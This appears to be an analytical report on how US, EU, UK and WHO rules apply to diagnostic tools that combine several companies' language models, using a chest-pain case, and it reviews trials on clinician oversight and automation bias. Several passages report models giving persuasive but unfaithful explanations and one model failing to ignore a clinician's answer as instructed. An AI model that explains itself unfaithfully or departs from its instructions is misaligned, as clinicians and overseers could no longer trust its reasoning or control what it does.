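The FDA has granted breakthrough designation to a handful of generative AI tools. The designation gives a developer more contact with the agency and faster review, but does not permit it to sell the product. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing a designated tool that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the report, and Modella AI has one for pathology images and clinical data. All three tools read images, so they could not have used the exemption. The FDA has also admitted generative AI products to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation.

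A formal policy may be months or years away. Covington draws a comparison with the FDA's earlier work on AI, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and led to the main guidance only years later. In the meantime the agency made policy through individual decisions, such as authorising the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had provided for them. The first company to seek authorisation for a multi-model diagnostic tool could shape the rules in the same way, for example by agreeing with the FDA on how to test a merging step. It would also bear the cost of finding out what the agency requires, which helps explain why many developers prefer to stay within the exemption.

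## What European, British and international rules require

If the hospital with the chest pain tool were in Paris, the developer could not avoid device rules by letting the physician review the basis of each recommendation, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017) has no such exemption. The AI Act of 2024 adds further duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws.

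### Rule 11 and the class of a diagnostic tool

Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Devices fall into class I, IIa, IIb or III, in rising order of risk. The maker of class I software can usually declare for itself that the product meets the rules. From class IIa upwards, the product must first be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this task.

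Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the regulation, classifies software by the harm that could follow from decisions based on it. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if they could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could lead to death or irreversible deterioration.

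The chest pain tool seems to belong in class III, because a physician who trusts its diagnosis of a heart attack may give blood thinners to a man with a torn aorta. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national device authorities, is a little more lenient because it also considers how much the software contributes to the decision. For a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, while software that only helps guide the physician's work-up is in class IIb. A tool that shows a single diagnosis looks like the first kind, and one that shows a ranked list looks more like the second. A European developer therefore also has a reason to show a list, but doing so would only lower the tool's class.

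The difference between class IIb and class III still matters for validation, because makers of class III devices normally have to run a clinical investigation (a study with human subjects) unless they qualify for an exception. Good results on published cases would probably not be enough.

The clinic version of the tool would probably be exempt in the United States, but it is at least class IIa in the EU. The physician using it has ample time to study its explanations, but Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do to the patient.

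### From medical device to high-risk AI

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws. For most diagnostic tools, the device class therefore determines whether the tool is high-risk, because it determines whether a notified body must carry out that assessment.

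A tool can also be high-risk because of what it is used for. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients. If the developer sold a version that decided who in the waiting room should be seen first, it would be high-risk on this ground as well. A public hospital would then have to assess the tool's effects on patients' fundamental rights before first using it.

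### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The dates that matter for a diagnostic tool are now as follows:

- 2 August 2025: the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began to apply, and enforcement followed a year later.
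- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules start for the uses in Annex III, including emergency triage.
- 2 August 2028: they start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

The main reason for the delay was missing standards. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Developers preparing now therefore have no official standard for adequate human oversight.

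Tools already on the market when the high-risk rules start also get a grace period, which lasts until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not explain whether replacing one of three component models is a significant change. There is a good case that it is, because a new model can change which diagnoses the tool gives. If so, the chest pain tool would lose its grace period the first time a vendor withdrew a model, probably within a year or two. The rule would also give the developer a reason to keep an outdated model for as long as possible. For systems intended for public authorities, which may well include public hospitals, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

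Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and delaying them does not fix that. She is largely right about the tool developer's duties, which have changed little. But the Omnibus also changed a model vendor's obligations to the developer, which is a substantive change for multi-model tools.

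### What the developer has to build and document

Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is the company that puts it on the market. For the chest pain tool, the provider is the developer, even though the developer trained none of the three models.

Article 9 requires the developer to run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. The developer must identify foreseeable risks, including those from predictable misuse, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. For a multi-model tool, the obvious risks include errors that the models share, a vote that discards a correct minority answer, and an unannounced change to a model. The Act does not name these risks, but a developer would find it hard to argue that they were unforeseeable.

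Under Article 12, the tool must automatically record events that help people spot risks and monitor its operation. The Act does not specify that each component model's reply counts as such an event. In the chest pain case, though, a log that held only the final answer, "heart attack", would not show whether all three models missed the dissection or one found it and was outvoted in the merging step.

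Article 13 requires the instructions for use to cover the tool's accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances that could make it dangerous. This information has to describe the whole tool, not its component models.

Article 10 may be the hardest to satisfy. It sets quality requirements for the data behind a high-risk system, including the training data if the system relies on trained models. For systems developed without such training, the requirements cover only the test data. The developer of the chest pain tool wrote prompts and a voting rule, so it could argue that the requirements cover only its test cases. But the tool depends on trained models, and a notified body might ask how the developer knows that their training data were suitable. The developer would need that information from three vendors, which are unlikely to disclose much.

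### Human oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
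- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop it safely.

The tool's current screen meets some of these conditions. The night physician can ignore "heart attack" and order a scan of the aorta. But it is doubtful whether the physician can interpret the output correctly, because the screen looks the same whether the models all agreed or split two to one.

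In a multi-model tool, the third model's reply is a diagnosis that any physician can read and act on, and showing it would take one line on the screen. This weakens the argument a developer might make that Article 14 does not mention component models and that a vote is an internal calculation, like the intermediate numbers that no one expects an X-ray program to display.

Article 14 requires the developer to enable the physician to stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that physicians catch any particular share of wrong recommendations. The "independent review" criterion in the United States also concerns only design, but meeting it can help take software outside device law, whereas in the EU oversight is an extra requirement for software that remains a regulated device.

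The developer can build oversight measures into the tool or specify measures for the hospital to carry out, so it has some room to shift the burden of oversight to the hospital. For example, it could leave the screen as it is and write in the instructions that physicians should consider dissection in every patient with chest pain. A hospital should read those instructions before signing the contract, since it will be required to follow them.

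### The hospital's duties

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a junior physician on a night shift can't depart from the tool's answer without permission from a consultant who is asleep, the hospital has not really given anyone the authority to override it.

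The hospital also has to monitor the tool and tell the developer about problems. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must also suspend use and inform the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Keeping them longer would be wise, because well after that a patient may complain or a pattern of missed dissections may emerge.

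Hospitals must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems. The Omnibus softened this duty and made clear that a hospital need not guarantee any specific level of knowledge. A short course on how the tool combines its models' replies would probably count, although it might do little to help a tired physician on a night shift.

### What the tool maker needs from each model vendor

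The vendors have separate duties as providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

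None of the general duties requires a vendor to show that its model can diagnose anything. They cover only the model, and the developer is responsible for its medical use. Article 25(4) requires the developer and each supplier to set out in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs to comply with the Act. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the provision to name AI models among the things supplied, and made breaches subject to fines, with a ceiling of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they offer general-purpose models.

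The Act leaves the contents of the agreement largely to the parties. The developer of the chest pain tool should ask each vendor for:

- a fixed model version, with notice before the vendor changes or withdraws it;
- known failures that matter in medicine, such as giving way to a user's mistaken suggestion;
- access to a new version early enough to test the whole tool with it;
- help in reconstructing what happened after a harmful recommendation, including any changes to filters outside the model.

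A separate contract clause should cover notice of model replacement, because Article 53 obliges vendors to keep their documentation up to date but sets no notice period for replacing a model. The developer also has to measure how often each model makes the same mistakes as the other two, because only the developer has all three sets of replies.

### A vendor that rules out medical use

Suppose the third vendor, whose model recognised the dissection, forbids customers from using its models for diagnosis. The developer might still hope that the Act would require the vendor to cooperate.

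Under Article 25(2) of the amended Act, if a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, describe known failures and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is written for complete AI systems, such as chatbots. Article 25(4), which covers model suppliers, contains no similar exception, so the developer can argue that the supplier must still sign an agreement.

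That argument probably wouldn't help much. The Act regulates what a supply agreement must contain, but it does not clearly force a company to supply a customer who is breaking its terms. The vendor could close the account, and the tool would suddenly lose a model. Without the vendor's cooperation, the developer would also struggle to complete its documentation for the notified body. The developer should replace the model before launch and validate the new configuration, even though that model was the only one with the right answer in this case.

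Many restrictions could be milder, such as terms that allow medical use only when a qualified professional reviews the model's output. A tool that hides its component models' replies may breach such a term even though a doctor makes every decision. The developer might point to the night physician as the reviewer, but the physician never sees the third model's reply because the vote has removed it.

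The ban can also apply to a hospital that has bought no medical tool. If the hospital told its staff to use a general chatbot for emergency diagnoses, it might have changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the developer's duties. The vendor would not have to help the hospital meet those duties if it had clearly ruled out that use.

### The revision of the device rules

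These duties could still change before they apply. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules. The *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) include amendments to Annex VIII, which contains Rule 11, so the classes described above may change.

The Commission's proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. Products under Section A laws have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B laws, and those laws are supposed to take over its requirements in time. Medical Device Network reports that Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, but the final Omnibus moved only machinery. According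 to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, medical technologies remain subject to "parallel requirements".

Supporters of the move reasonably want manufacturers to find all their requirements in one law. The effect on a multi-model tool would depend largely on which provisions the device rules took over. Under the Omnibus, laws in Section B are expected to incorporate the equivalent of Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight, but that range excludes the vendor's agreement in Article 25 and the hospital's duties in Article 26. Unless lawmakers added these separately, the developer could lose its best legal means of getting information from the vendors.

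The revision is not law yet. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament planned to vote in December. On 8 December 2026, health ministers reached a political agreement on a compromise from the Irish presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The agreement is the governments' common position, and they still have to agree on a final text with Parliament.

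Even if devices stay in Section A, the Commission may reduce some duties. By 2 August 2027 it has to specify where device makers can skip AI Act requirements because device law already protects patients equally well. It can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include human oversight and the vendor's agreement, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

### The United Kingdom

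The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. The law in Great Britain still derives from older EU directives and has no equivalent of Rule 11, so manufacturers can classify much diagnostic software as class I themselves.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, published its recommendations on 10 September. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission sees self-declared class I products as a weakness because regulators know little about their risks and benefits. The commission wants some of these products to face more scrutiny before use. In its earlier research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards.

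Two of the recommendations would suit the chest pain tool well. Under staged authorisation, a product could first go to hospitals that are ready to control its risks and gather evidence, and get full authorisation later. The MHRA would need a way to approve planned changes in advance, much as the FDA does with change control plans. The commission argues that current rules make it hard to keep AI models up to date.

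The commission also wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to share responsibility. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital should record what each promises to do about risk, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This would help the night physician, though here too the developer would need matching promises from its model vendors.

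The government has yet to respond to these recommendations. Meanwhile, the MHRA has clarified that ambient voice tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, are not medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. But such a summary could become the input to the chest pain tool. If it left out the patient's remark about his back, an unregulated product would have caused a regulated one to fail.

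NHS clinical safety standards in England cover part of this gap. DCB0129 requires the maker of a health IT system to keep a log of hazards and a reasoned case that the system is safe, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that installs it. These standards can apply to health software that is not a medical device, so a hospital could list "summary omits a symptom" as a hazard and decide who must check the notes.

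### The World Health Organization

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other kinds of data. The guidance makes more than 40 recommendations, mostly for governments, companies and health services. Like the AI Act, it distinguishes between the company that develops a general model, the company that builds a health product on it and the organisation that uses the product.

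The WHO recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve these models for health care. It also calls for independent audits after release when a model is widely used, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race or disability. It warns that clinicians may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught. The recommendations are not binding, and they are likely to be most useful in countries without their own AI laws, where a health ministry could write them into its purchasing contracts.

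### How the demands compare

The table uses the clinic version of the tool, since the emergency version would be a device in the United States too.

| | US exemption | EU device rules and AI Act | UK | WHO guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the clinic version | Probably not a device | Device in class IIa or higher, and high-risk AI | Device, possibly in self-declared class I | A government agency should assess it |
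| Check before sale | None by the FDA | Notified body | Often none for class I | Recommended |
| Clinician's ability to review | A condition of the exemption | A legal duty from August 2028 | Part of the recommended transparency for users | Recommended safeguard |
| Help from model vendors | No duty | Written agreement from August 2028 | The recommended contracts cover maker and hospital | Advice for each company in the chain |

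### Tools built from several companies' models

The EU laws and the WHO guidance contain no specific rules for a tool that combines several companies' models, and HTN's account of the British recommendations mentions none. Article 25(4) of the AI Act comes closest because it applies to each supplier separately, so the chest pain tool's developer has three agreements to negotiate. But no provision covers how the models' outputs relate to one another, such as how independent their errors should be or whether a physician should be shown when the models disagree.

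Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office generally supervises an AI system when the same company, or group of companies, made both the system and the general-purpose model it uses. Medical devices are exempt from this rule, which would not cover a developer that buys its models from others anyway. National authorities will therefore supervise the chest pain tool, while the AI Office supervises the three models.

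If the man with the torn aorta were harmed, a national authority could obtain the tool's logs and test results from the developer. If the authority also needed to know whether the first vendor had changed its model that week, and the vendor refused to say, the authority could ask the AI Office to get the information. It might have to do the same for the second vendor, whose model gave the same wrong answer.

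## What a supervising clinician can and cannot catch

American and European rules set no minimum share of wrong recommendations that clinicians must catch. A hospital using the chest pain tool still needs to know how often the night physician would notice a wrong diagnosis of "heart attack" and how often they would reject a correct one.

### Oversight and sign-off

Oversight is meaningful if the clinician has a realistic chance of reaching a different answer from the tool's and acting on it. That chance depends first on the clinician having information that the tool lacks. The tool has only the nurse's notes, but the physician can question and examine the man, and can check, for example, for a large difference in blood pressure between his arms, which can be a sign of dissection.

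The physician also needs time to examine the man, the skill to interpret the findings, and the authority to order a scan without first persuading a colleague who trusts the tool. Finally, the physician needs a reason to check the diagnosis. If the tool was right about the last 200 patients and displays "heart attack" in the usual way, nothing prompts the physician to examine this patient more closely.

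Physicians can sign off on recommendations without properly checking them. A physician who has to approve 60 recommendations in the last half hour of a shift has 30 seconds for each, and the hospital's records will still show that a doctor reviewed them all. Following up on the patients can reveal whether physicians were checking the recommendations. If they changed none of 500 recommendations and 50 turned out to be wrong, they were only signing off. A high rate of changes does not prove good oversight either, since some changes may have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

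### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The clinician corrects a share *c* of its errors, which means replacing a wrong answer with the right one, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right answers. Then:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the tool's errors that survive the review, and the second covers the errors that the review creates.

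A tool that is wrong 20% of the time makes 200 errors in 1,000 patients. If a clinician reviews every case and corrects 30% of those errors, 140 remain. If the clinician also overrides 5% of the 800 correct answers, that adds 40 new errors. The total is then 180, so the review lowers the error rate only from 20% to 18%.

Review lowers the error rate if the clinician corrects more errors than they create, that is, if *c* exceeds *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. The table shows this threshold for a clinician who overrides 5% of right answers.

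| Tool's error rate | Share of errors the clinician has to correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | more than 20% |
| 10% | more than 45% |
| 5% | more than 95% |
| 4% | impossible, even if the clinician corrects every error |

If clinicians review a tool the same way as it improves, their review becomes less useful and eventually harmful, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change wrongly. Their behaviour would probably change, though. Clinicians who find a tool reliable may override it less, which lowers *f*, but they may also check it less, which lowers *c*. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since developers are likely to fix the obvious ones first.

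The formula counts every error equally, but a few rare errors do most of the harm. This is the main objection to concluding that hospitals should stop reviewing a tool once it is good enough. If an uncorrected error does *k* times as much harm as a wrong override, the threshold for *c* falls to *f*(1 − *e*)/(*ke*). With *e* and *f* both at 5% and *k* at 20, review does more good than harm if the clinician corrects more than about 5% of errors, instead of 95%.

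This objection is convincing for chest pain, where an unnecessary scan does much less harm than giving blood thinners to a man with a torn aorta. But it depends on wrong overrides being mostly mild. A physician can also dismiss a correct warning of such a tear, which could be as dangerous as anything the tool does. Physicians may also be worst at catching rare errors, because they have little practice with them.

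A hospital therefore needs separate values of *c* and *f* for the most dangerous diseases. Real dissections are too rare for the hospital to estimate these values quickly, but physicians could work through old cases in a simulation that includes some wrong recommendations. The hospital could also make wrong overrides less harmful by letting physicians add tests freely but asking them to get a second opinion before dismissing a warning of dissection.

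### Deliberately faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that tested whether physicians notice bad advice from a language model. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians and inserted errors into the recommendations this group saw for three of the six cases.

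The physicians given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 for first-choice diagnosis.

These averages understate the effect, because only half of the cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy on the affected cases by about 29 points, from roughly 90% to 62%. We can't treat 62% as the share of errors the physicians caught, because some may never have opened the faulty advice. Using it was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

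The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether faulty advice is worse than none. It is good evidence that a 20-hour course does not remove automation bias. A shorter course for emergency department staff is unlikely to do better, because physicians there are more tired and rushed than in a trial.

### Physicians with and without a chatbot

In an earlier trial, physicians instead failed to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve physicians' performance. The median score was 74% for physicians with only conventional resources and 92% for the model working alone.

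The physicians would have scored about 92% if they had copied the model's answers, so they must have rejected much of its good advice or never obtained it. The researchers favoured the second explanation and suggested that the physicians lacked experience writing prompts. About a third had never used generative AI before.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* to test whether a better arrangement would help. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. One group saw the model's opinion before answering, while the other answered first, then consulted the model and could revise.

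Physicians scored 85% with the model's opinion first, 82% with it second, and 75% without it. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The model seems to have helped mainly by preventing very poor answers.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later revised them, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time, which often helps even without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, revising the answer raised the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

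Trials like these are the right way to test whether a clinician and a tool do better together than either does alone. So far, there is clearer evidence that the model improves physicians' performance than that physicians improve the model's. But the physicians worked from written cases and could not examine the patient, so they lacked the information that makes a supervisor most useful.

### Loss of skill after routine use

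A supervisor's skill may decline if the tool does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

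The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so something other than the software may have caused part of the fall. For example, patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring because those are the most dangerous.

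A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
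| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial had so few doctors that it could have missed a moderate loss of skill. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

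The two studies used different software and measures. The doctors in Poland also kept switching between days with and without AI, and may have become used to waiting for the software's marks. Loss of skill after a few months therefore looks possible but not inevitable. Neither study involved language models or diagnosis from a patient's history.

Even a small drop in the share of errors the clinician corrects could matter for the chest pain tool. In the example with 1,000 patients, the clinician corrects 30% of the tool's errors. If that share falls to 20% and the clinician still overrides 5% of right answers, the final error rate is 20%, the same as without review.

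### What a written explanation reveals

A physician who judges a recommendation by reading the model's explanation can catch factual mistakes. In one simulated case from Google's study of physician oversight, the AI's summary missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician could find this mistake by comparing the summary with the conversation.

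It is much harder to tell from an explanation how the model reached its answer. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Suppose a model returns "heart attack" because that diagnosis usually follows similar notes, and then writes a paragraph about the patient's age and blood pressure. Everything in the paragraph may be true, but the physician would be checking an argument that played no part in the answer.

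In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) call persuasive but unfaithful explanations from language models "digital sophistry". They cite earlier research, including a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that clinicians should compare several models' answers instead of relying on one model's explanation of its own answer.

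*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, provides some evidence of how clinicians use explanations. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each received 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as five ranked diagnoses with a short reason for each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

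Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, while the other two formats made no significant difference. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or as the first entry on its list. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Form of advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
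|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

In this study, radiologists accepted wrong advice by far the most often when they saw a ranked list, the format that the FDA's exemption encourages. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The comparison was uneven, however, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers kept only cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. A hospital should test a list on its own physicians before assuming that it helps them consider other diagnoses.

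Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan without relying on the explanation. These cases show that GPT-4 could give wrong reasons for a right answer, so a physician cannot safely judge an answer by the quality of the reasons.

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and 6% to 9% of its right ones. Yet they were less accurate than GPT-4 alone, which was right in 80% of cases. According to the threshold formula, they must have replaced fewer than 37% of its wrong diagnoses with the right one. With the chest pain tool, a physician who doubts "heart attack" but doesn't know the right diagnosis could still prevent harm by ordering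 a scan before giving blood thinners.

### Five arrangements for the chest pain case

The same three models, with the same three replies, could support the night physician in several ways.

| Arrangement | What the physician sees |
|---|---|
| The physician commits first | An empty box for a diagnosis, and the tool's answer only after the physician has filled it in |
| Silent second check | Nothing, unless the tool finds a serious problem with the physician's plan |
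| Approval afterwards | A finished summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, ready to edit or approve |
| Displayed disagreement | "Heart attack: two models. Aortic dissection: one model." |
| Escalation | A notice that the models disagree and that a senior physician has to review the case |

Having the physician write down a diagnosis before seeing the tool's output protects a good first judgement but does little to improve a bad one. Suppose the patient has a dissection and the tool suggests a heart attack. A physician who has already written "possible dissection" has a disagreement to resolve and doesn't start from the tool's answer, but one who has written "heart attack" has the mistake confirmed.

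Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between physicians who consulted the model first and those who committed to their own answer first, although the trial was too small to detect a gap of a few points. On final diagnoses and next steps, physicians who consulted the model first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. This is evidence against committing first, at least when the model is usually right. However, the trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, and committing first should help most when the advice is wrong.

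The order in which the clinician and the model answered also affected the model's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the model went first. The model had instructions to ignore the clinician's answer but evidently did not always follow them. A developer can avoid this by running the models before the clinician answers and showing their replies only afterwards.

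In a **silent second check**, the tool compares the physician's plan with its own analysis and interrupts only if it finds a serious problem. The tool in the Nairobi clinics worked roughly this way, and its success is the best reason to consider the arrangement. Abtahi and colleagues also describe CoRaX, a "virtual second reader" that looks for abnormalities after the radiologist has finished. It corrected about 21% of simulated oversights.

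If the physician plans to treat the man with chest pain for a heart attack, the tool will show no warning if it checks this plan against the majority vote, but it will warn about dissection if it checks each model's reply for dangerous diseases that the physician has not considered. Physicians may also come to take the absence of a warning as approval, when it may only mean that all three models have made the same mistake.

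*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients by text but may not give a diagnosis or advice during the interview. Afterwards it writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician can read the whole conversation, edit any part of the summary, and then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ran the interview, checked it for forbidden advice and wrote the summary, so the system did not combine different models.

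The study used 60 invented cases with actors as patients. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience reviewed AMIE's work, along with interviews and notes by less experienced doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewers did not know who or what had produced the material. They approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing took about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study.

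Independent physicians then judged the diagnoses before and after editing. The edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. The formula predicts this pattern for a fairly accurate system, and AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases. Edits to the human groups' work helped somewhat more often, improving the diagnosis in 17% to 20% of cases.

The result may understate how well the reviewers did. They often shortened AMIE's long notes, for instance by removing the reasons for its diagnoses, and the judges may have counted this as a loss of quality. The reviewers consistently corrected invented facts. In interviews, they complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient, so under the study's design they could not get the new information that would have helped most. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing the notes took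 considerable mental effort.

Having a clinician give approval afterwards could suit the clinic version of the chest pain tool, because patients there can wait for a reply. It would be dangerous in the emergency department, where the man needs an examination at once.

Abtahi and colleagues propose MEDLEY, a concept that keeps the minority answers a vote would discard. In a demonstration, they sent invented cases to more than 30 language models and sorted the diagnoses into primary (from at least 30% of models), alternative (10% to 29%) and minority (under 10%), so that a clinician could consider all of them.

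In one example, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin has chest pain, tiredness and a fever that comes and goes. Four models each gave a different diagnosis: inflammation of the heart muscle, inflammation of the sac around the heart, an anxiety disorder, and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease. The display showed that an inflamed heart would fit several of these answers, and kept the inherited disease on the list. A majority vote could not have selected a diagnosis, because no two models agreed.

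MEDLEY has had no clinical testing, and long lists could do harm. In a case of kidney disease, the models proposed 58 alternative diagnoses. No emergency physician could consider them all, and Abtahi and colleagues accept that too many opinions may make decisions worse. The thresholds would also work differently with three models, because a single reply is 33% of the total. "Aortic dissection" would therefore count as primary alongside "heart attack". That would be a good result for this man, but the screen would show an unfounded diagnosis from any one model just as prominently.

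Physicians did benefit from a simpler signal in a recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians trained to use AI reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which included deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

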